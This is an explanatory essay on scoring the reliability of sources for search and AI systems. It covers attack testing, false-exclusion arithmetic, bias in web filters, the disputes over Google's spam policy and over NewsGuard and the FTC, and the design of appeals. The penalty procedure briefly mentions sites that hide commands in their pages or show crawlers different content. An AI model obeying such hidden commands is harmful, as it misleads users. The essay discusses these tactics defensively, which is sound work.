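The builder needs sources whose true reliability is known. Old records with confirmed outcomes are the best starting point, and the builder can add simulated attackers. The honest sources should include newcomers, specialists and sources that the system rarely checks, because the defences are most likely to harm these three groups.

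1. Run the system without an attack and compare it with a simple rule, such as giving every source an equal vote. Otherwise, a method that is better in general may seem better at resisting attacks.
2. Run each attack separately. Include sources that turn completely bad, sources that lie only on valuable questions, and sources that change their names whenever their scores fall below a newcomer's.
3. Raise the share of dishonest raters from 10% to 60% and note where the system fails. Then estimate the cost of reaching that share. A system that fails at 50% has little protection if new accounts are free and count as much as old ones.
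4. Use the same cut-offs and selection rule as the finished system.
5. Give the formula and a budget to people who didn't build the system, and let them combine attacks.
6. Switch off the scoring service. If the system then accepts every source, an attacker can get a blocked source back in by overloading the service.
7. Repeat the tests after any change to the formula, and keep testing excluded sources after launch.

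Each test should run many times with different random choices. Even if an attack fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%.

Testers can then compare the results with what an attacker stands to gain. Suppose a camouflaged source publishes three false reports before its score falls, and each misleads 200 people. If the attacker earns $1 for each person misled and spends $400 building a good record, the attacker makes a $200 profit. Requiring a second independent source for the most valuable questions might cut the total number of people misled from 600 to 100. The attacker would then lose $300, but the system would also leave some of those questions unanswered because only one honest source had covered them.

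## Preventing unfair exclusion and handling appeals

Even an accurate test for manipulation can exclude more honest sources than manipulative ones, because honest sources are far more common. Suppose a search system draws on 10,000 sources, of which 2%, or 200, are manipulative. A test catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

- manipulative sources removed: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- honest sources removed: 0.03 × 9,800 = 294
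- honest share of all removals: 294 / (190 + 294) = 61%

The test works very well for users, because only 10 manipulative sources remain, about 0.1% of the total. But a removed publisher is more likely to be honest than not.

The last figure depends on how common manipulation is. If 20% of the sources were manipulative, the same test would remove 1,900 of them and 240 honest ones, so only 11% of the removals would be mistakes. A test that performs well on a batch of suspicious new domains can therefore do badly on the whole web.

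### How the threshold and the penalty change the harm

Suppose the test gives each source a suspicion score, and the scores of honest and manipulative sources form two bell curves of equal width. If the builder raises the threshold until the test flags only 0.5% of honest sources, the test still catches 83% of manipulative ones. If it flags only 0.1% of honest sources, it catches 67% of manipulative ones. Suppose also that each source gets 1,000 visits a month through the system, and that ranking a source lower halves its visits.

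| Rule | Honest sources removed | Monthly visits honest sources lose | Monthly visits manipulative sources keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at the 3% threshold | 294 | 294,000 | 10,000 |
| Remove at the 0.5% threshold | 49 | 49,000 | 34,000 |
| Remove at the 0.1% threshold | 10 | 10,000 | 66,000 |
| Rank lower at the 3% threshold | 0 | 147,000 | 105,000 |
| Remove at 0.1%, rank lower from there to 3% | 10 | 152,000 | 38,000 |

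Removing sources at the 0.5% threshold takes fewer visits from honest sources than the graduated rule in the last row does, although the graduated rule sounds the fairest. It also leaves manipulative sources with slightly fewer visits. In this example, a better threshold helps more than a milder penalty. The graduated rule's one advantage is that only 10 honest publishers lose all their visits, compared with 49 with removal.

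As with declining to answer, the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Moving from the 0.5% threshold to the 3% one prevents 24,000 visits to manipulative sources but also prevents 245,000 visits to honest ones. That is worthwhile only if a visit to a manipulative source does at least about ten times as much harm as a lost visit to an honest one.

A second check helps more than either adjustment, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. If the 484 flagged sources went through an independent check with the same error rates, about 181 manipulative and 9 honest ones would fail both. But a reviewer who sees the first verdict and looks at the same evidence will tend to agree with it. If the second check repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 147 honest sources would still be excluded. At two hours per source, the reviews would take one person about six months.

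### Who is excluded by mistake

These mistakes affect newcomers and small outlets most. Confidence floors like Cairn's count against newcomers, however good they are. Small outlets are more vulnerable to chance because fewer of their statements have been checked. A newspaper that is right 90% of the time and has had only five statements checked has an 8% chance of at least two errors, which would put its Beta score at 0.57 or lower and exclude it if the cut-off were 0.6. An equally reliable newspaper with 100 checks would almost never score that low.

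Outlets that publish in languages other than English often have no rating, and automatic checks can also underrate them. Suppose a program wrongly marks 2% of true statements as false in English and 10% in Swahili. An English newspaper and a Swahili newspaper that are each right 90% of the time would then score 88% and 81%, and a cut-off of 85% would exclude the Swahili one.

The *Courier* faced a penalty for being right too early about the moved meeting, and such penalties can last for years. In the 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was a major cause of stomach ulcers, when most specialists blamed stress and acid. They won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A system that scored sources by agreement would have marked down any journal that published their work. Most claims that contradict the experts are wrong, so a system shouldn't reward dissent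 for its own sake. But it can mark a claim as disputed, leave it out of the score, and rescore the sources on both sides once better evidence arrives.

The best-documented bias concerns dialect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a training dataset that Google made from Common Crawl. Google filtered out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual or offensive. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English. The percentages are uncertain because a program guessed each page's dialect, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The filter was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of these pages contained nothing sexual or offensive.

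*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) reports a less obvious bias in the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular links. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this kind of filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The filter also gave similar scores to news sources with good and bad records on facts. A builder who used it to score reliability would have penalised students for where they lived and learned very little about their accuracy.

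Both studies examined filters that developers have since replaced, but later work found related problems. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) used 10.3 million website owners' descriptions of themselves to test ten filters. Some "quality" filters mostly selected for topic, and some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world. Programs that detect machine-written text raise the same concern, because a scoring system might use one to mark down AI-generated sites. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven of these programs on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the programs attributed 61% of the essays to a machine. Newer detectors may do better, but builders should test them on non-native speakers' writing before using them.

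### The dispute over Google's site reputation policy

Google introduced its site reputation policy in March 2024 and widened it that November. A typical target is an outside company's casino guide on a medical site. A Google reviewer who finds a violation can impose a *manual action*, which lowers the affected pages in search results.

Publishers complained that Google's spam policy penalised legitimate business. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* explains that news organisations commonly earn money from sponsored sections, product reviews with sales links and commercial partnerships. A manual action could remove this kind of content from search almost overnight.

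On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to treat businesses fairly. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025), the Commission was concerned that the policy penalised "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the company offered to change the policy in May 2026.

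Google announced the resulting change in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) on 28 August, two days before it took effect. A manual action still lowers the affected section's search ranking outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), but it has no effect for people searching inside the area. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that "over time" it ranks independently.

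Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separating a section from its host site to withdrawing a subsidy. For reputation scores, separation means scoring the section on its own record. Suppose a newspaper scores 0.90, and the articles in its coupon section would score 0.60 by themselves. Inheriting the newspaper's score gives the section an advantage it hasn't earned, and a penalty that cuts its score to 0.20 puts it lower than its record justifies. Separation gives it 0.60. If the reviewer has made a mistake and the coupons are excellent, a separated section can still earn a high score without having to win an appeal, as a demoted one would.

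Google defends the old rule by saying it needs to act quickly against publishers who sell the use of their reputation. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the change could let more low-quality pages into European results, and that the policy generally spared advertising that was clearly distinct from a site's own articles. Separation does seem slower, and Google has given no timetable for it. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy", which he said had "unfairly penalised publishers". Google has not fully repealed the policy, since it still issues manual actions and applies them everywhere else.

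The two sides also described the old penalty differently. The Commission said Google was demoting publishers' "websites and content", which suggests that whole sites suffered, while Google maintains that a manual action never affected the rest of a site. Data on publishers' traffic before and after manual actions could help settle this, as could the number of actions Google reversed on appeal, but Google's announcement included neither.

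The change does give researchers a chance to measure the effects. The same page can now rank differently in Berlin and Boston, so they could run identical searches in both cities and compare how much spam appears and how many legitimate sections are missing. They would have to account for other differences between the two versions of Google, and for its automatic ranking systems, which the change does not affect, according to The Next Web.

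Google still notifies site owners of manual actions through Search Console, its service for website owners, and they can still ask it to reconsider. After that, "eligible" sites can now take a dispute to mediation, though the announcement doesn't define who is eligible. Google also doesn't promise in the announcement to tell publishers when it has separated a section of their site, so a publisher could lose traffic and have no decision to appeal.

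### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings of news sites to decide where to place ads, so a low rating can cost a publisher money. NewsGuard's dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is about whether a company that rates sources can itself be treated unfairly.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, by FTC chairman Ferguson, sets out the agency's case. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had agreed to withhold advertising from publishers that shared lists marked as unsuitable. A company may normally advertise where it likes, but an agreement between competitors to boycott a publisher can be illegal. Ferguson treats the fact that 17 organisations, including NewsGuard, had such demands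 outstanding as evidence that the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out.

Shared lists can harm honest sources even without any illegal agreement, because a mistake that matters little in one system can be serious when many systems copy it. Suppose ten AI systems each run their own test and wrongly exclude 3% of honest sources. If their mistakes are independent, almost none of the 9,800 honest sources will be excluded by five or more systems. But if all ten buy the same list, with the same error rate, all ten will exclude the same 294 honest sources.

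NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism protected by the US Constitution and that the FTC was punishing it for them. In November 2024, before becoming FTC chairman, Ferguson had written that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard turned over more than 41,000 pages of documents and said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had less than 0.1% of the market for such services, which would make it an unlikely organiser of a boycott. Ferguson replied that investigations always impose costs, that FTC staff had narrowed the demand in January 2026, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published.

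In its petition to the FTC, NewsGuard (2026) cited pairs of outlets as evidence that its ratings are not biased. For example, Fox News scored higher than the liberal channel MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* scored higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. These pairs show that conservative outlets can score well, but NewsGuard chose them itself. The study by Lühring and colleagues is better evidence. It attributed the lower average score of right-leaning outlets to their editorial practices.

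The FTC also restricted how one large customer could use such ratings. In June 2025 it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic, on condition that the merged company made no agreements to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that the wording was too weak and asked the FTC to make the condition cover NewsGuard, according to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. Two other conservative groups and the British channel GB News raised similar concerns. In September the FTC expanded its definition of a viewpoint to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

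Ferguson says that this was a response to public comments and that it applies to every rating service without naming any. NewsGuard says the wording effectively bars Omnicom from being its customer. The wording is broad and might cover even a score calculated entirely from checked facts, because a finding that a report is false could count as a view on its veracity.

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026. In March, Ferguson wrote the FTC's order rejecting the company's petition to cancel the demand. The petition had cited his public statements as evidence of retaliation, so he was judging a complaint about himself. He concluded that the statements reflected legitimate enforcement priorities.

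On 15 April the FTC (2026) and a group of states announced action over alleged collusion between the largest advertising agencies. Dentsu, WPP and Publicis accepted conditions like Omnicom's. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that agencies may still consider a publisher's viewpoint when a client tells them to. Two days later the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying that the settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made things worse by closing more of the market to it.

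According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. She allowed NewsGuard to ask again, and the company appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

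NewsGuard seems to have the stronger argument about the FTC's conduct. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, also considers the demand retaliatory, and notes that in August 2025 another judge found a retaliatory motive behind a similar FTC demand to the media watchdog Media Matters. The FTC was appealing that decision. A court victory for NewsGuard would establish that the government had treated it unlawfully, but would not settle whether Newsmax's score was fair.

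The conditions apply to advertising companies, so AI developers can still license the ratings. They would be wise not to depend on one supplier, though, because they would inherit its mistakes and a legal dispute could cut off their data. Developers could also let users choose between several sets of ratings, much as the agencies are allowed to follow a client's instructions.

### A procedure for penalties and appeals

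To see how a fairer process might work, suppose an outside company supplies the *Northgate Courier*'s health pages. A system finds five false claims about vitamins there and plans to stop using the pages.

It should first send the *Courier* a notice that lists the five claims, the evidence against them, the pages affected, the penalty and the way to appeal. The same information should be available to anyone who looks up the paper's address, because many publishers won't have registered with the system. For ordinary errors, the penalty can wait two weeks to give the paper time to reply. Hidden commands or malicious code call for immediate removal, with the notice sent afterwards.

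A detailed notice also helps a cheat, who can open a hundred test sites and learn from the notices what the system detects. The system should disclose its evidence about the claims but not its thresholds or its methods of linking accounts. A cheat can also use the two weeks to mislead more people, so during that time the system should require a second source for anything it takes from the health pages.

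The penalty should cover only the health pages, since the news reporters didn't write them. A dishonest publisher could move the same material to a new section after each penalty, so the record should identify the supplier as well as the address. If several sections have been penalised, a new one should start with a lower score than the site's.

The *Courier* may accept that the claims were false and correct them, or appeal because it believes they were true. A correction can end the penalty, but the original errors should stay in the record. Otherwise a publisher could profit from a false story for a week, then correct the story and erase the evidence. The publisher also has to fix the claims, not just hide them. Rijo notes that under Google's guidance, publishers can't end a manual action by marking the pages so that search engines leave them out.

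Appeals need limits too, because a language model can write thousands of them in minutes. A fee would deter spam, but it would also deter small newspapers. Allowing each operator one open appeal at a time is fairer, if the system can tell which sites share an operator.

Even a good appeals process will miss most mistakes if honest publishers don't use it. Suppose half of the 294 honest sources excluded in the opening example appeal, as do 90% of the 190 manipulative ones. If reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly, they restore 132 honest sources and 17 manipulative ones. That leaves 162 honest sources excluded, 147 of which never appealed. About 47% of appeals succeed, which understates the share of exclusions that were wrong (61%).

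Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. NewsGuard's petition to the FTC had no such reviewer, and NewsGuard has a similar weakness because it makes the final decision on complaints about its own ratings. The reviewer should be able to read the source's language and should not see its score before examining the evidence. Publishers may try to pick a sympathetic reviewer or pressure one, so the system should assign cases at random and include some with known answers to check reviewers' accuracy. If the company that runs the system pays the reviewers, their pay should not depend on their decisions.

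Penalties should also expire. For example, the *Courier*'s health pages would return after six months unless the system had found new errors. Expiry helps publishers who never appealed, but it also lets dishonest ones wait out the penalty. Returning sources should therefore start with low confidence and little influence, and a second offence should bring a longer penalty. The old evidence should stay on file because age doesn't make it false.

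The system can detect new errors or improvements in excluded sources only if it keeps sampling them. Testing 20 statements from each of the 484 excluded sources would require 9,680 checks. A source with all 20 statements correct would have a Wilson lower bound of 0.84 on its accuracy, which is good evidence that it deserves another chance. A website can cheat by recognising the system's visits and showing it accurate pages while showing other visitors false ones. Some checks should therefore come from ordinary internet connections at irregular times. The test also has to match the reason for exclusion, since accurate statements don't show that a source has stopped hiding commands in its pages.

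### Error rates to publish by language, size and viewpoint

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. The 3% in the opening example might be made up like this:

| Language of source | Honest sources | Wrongly excluded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 105 | 1.5% |
| Other languages | 2,800 | 189 | 6.75% |
| All | 9,800 | 294 | 3% |

A company that runs a scoring system should publish the following figures for each language, for small, medium and large sources, and for each broad political viewpoint:

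- the share of honest sources that it excludes or ranks lower;
- the share of excluded sources that turn out to be honest;
- the share of manipulative sources that it misses;
- the share of sources with too little evidence for a score;
- the share of penalised sources that appeal, the share of appeals that succeed and the typical wait for a decision.

To calculate the first three, the company must find out which sources are honest. It can give outside experts random samples of accepted and excluded sources without saying which is which. A sample of 100 of the 484 excluded sources would estimate the share that are honest to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring a 3% false-exclusion rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 honest sources in each group. Many languages don't have that many, so the company should publish the raw numbers for them and combine several years of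 data.

Viewpoint is the hardest category, because people disagree about where an outlet belongs. The company can use two or three published classifications and report whether the results depend on which one it uses. It should compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group. For example, the system is biased if experts judge that it wrongly excluded 4% of the honest right-leaning sources and 1% of the honest left-leaning ones. Excluding 10% of all right-leaning sources and 5% of all left-leaning ones isn't enough to show bias, because the groups may differ in accuracy. Comparing mistakes would also test NewsGuard's ratings better than its list of outlet pairs does.

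Publishing these rates could help cheats. If the system misses 30% of manipulative sources in one language and 5% in another, a cheat will know which language to use. The company could give the detailed miss rates to outside auditors immediately and publish them a few months later, once it has had time to fix the weakness. It has no similar reason to delay publishing the false-exclusion rates, which honest publishers need in order to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble.
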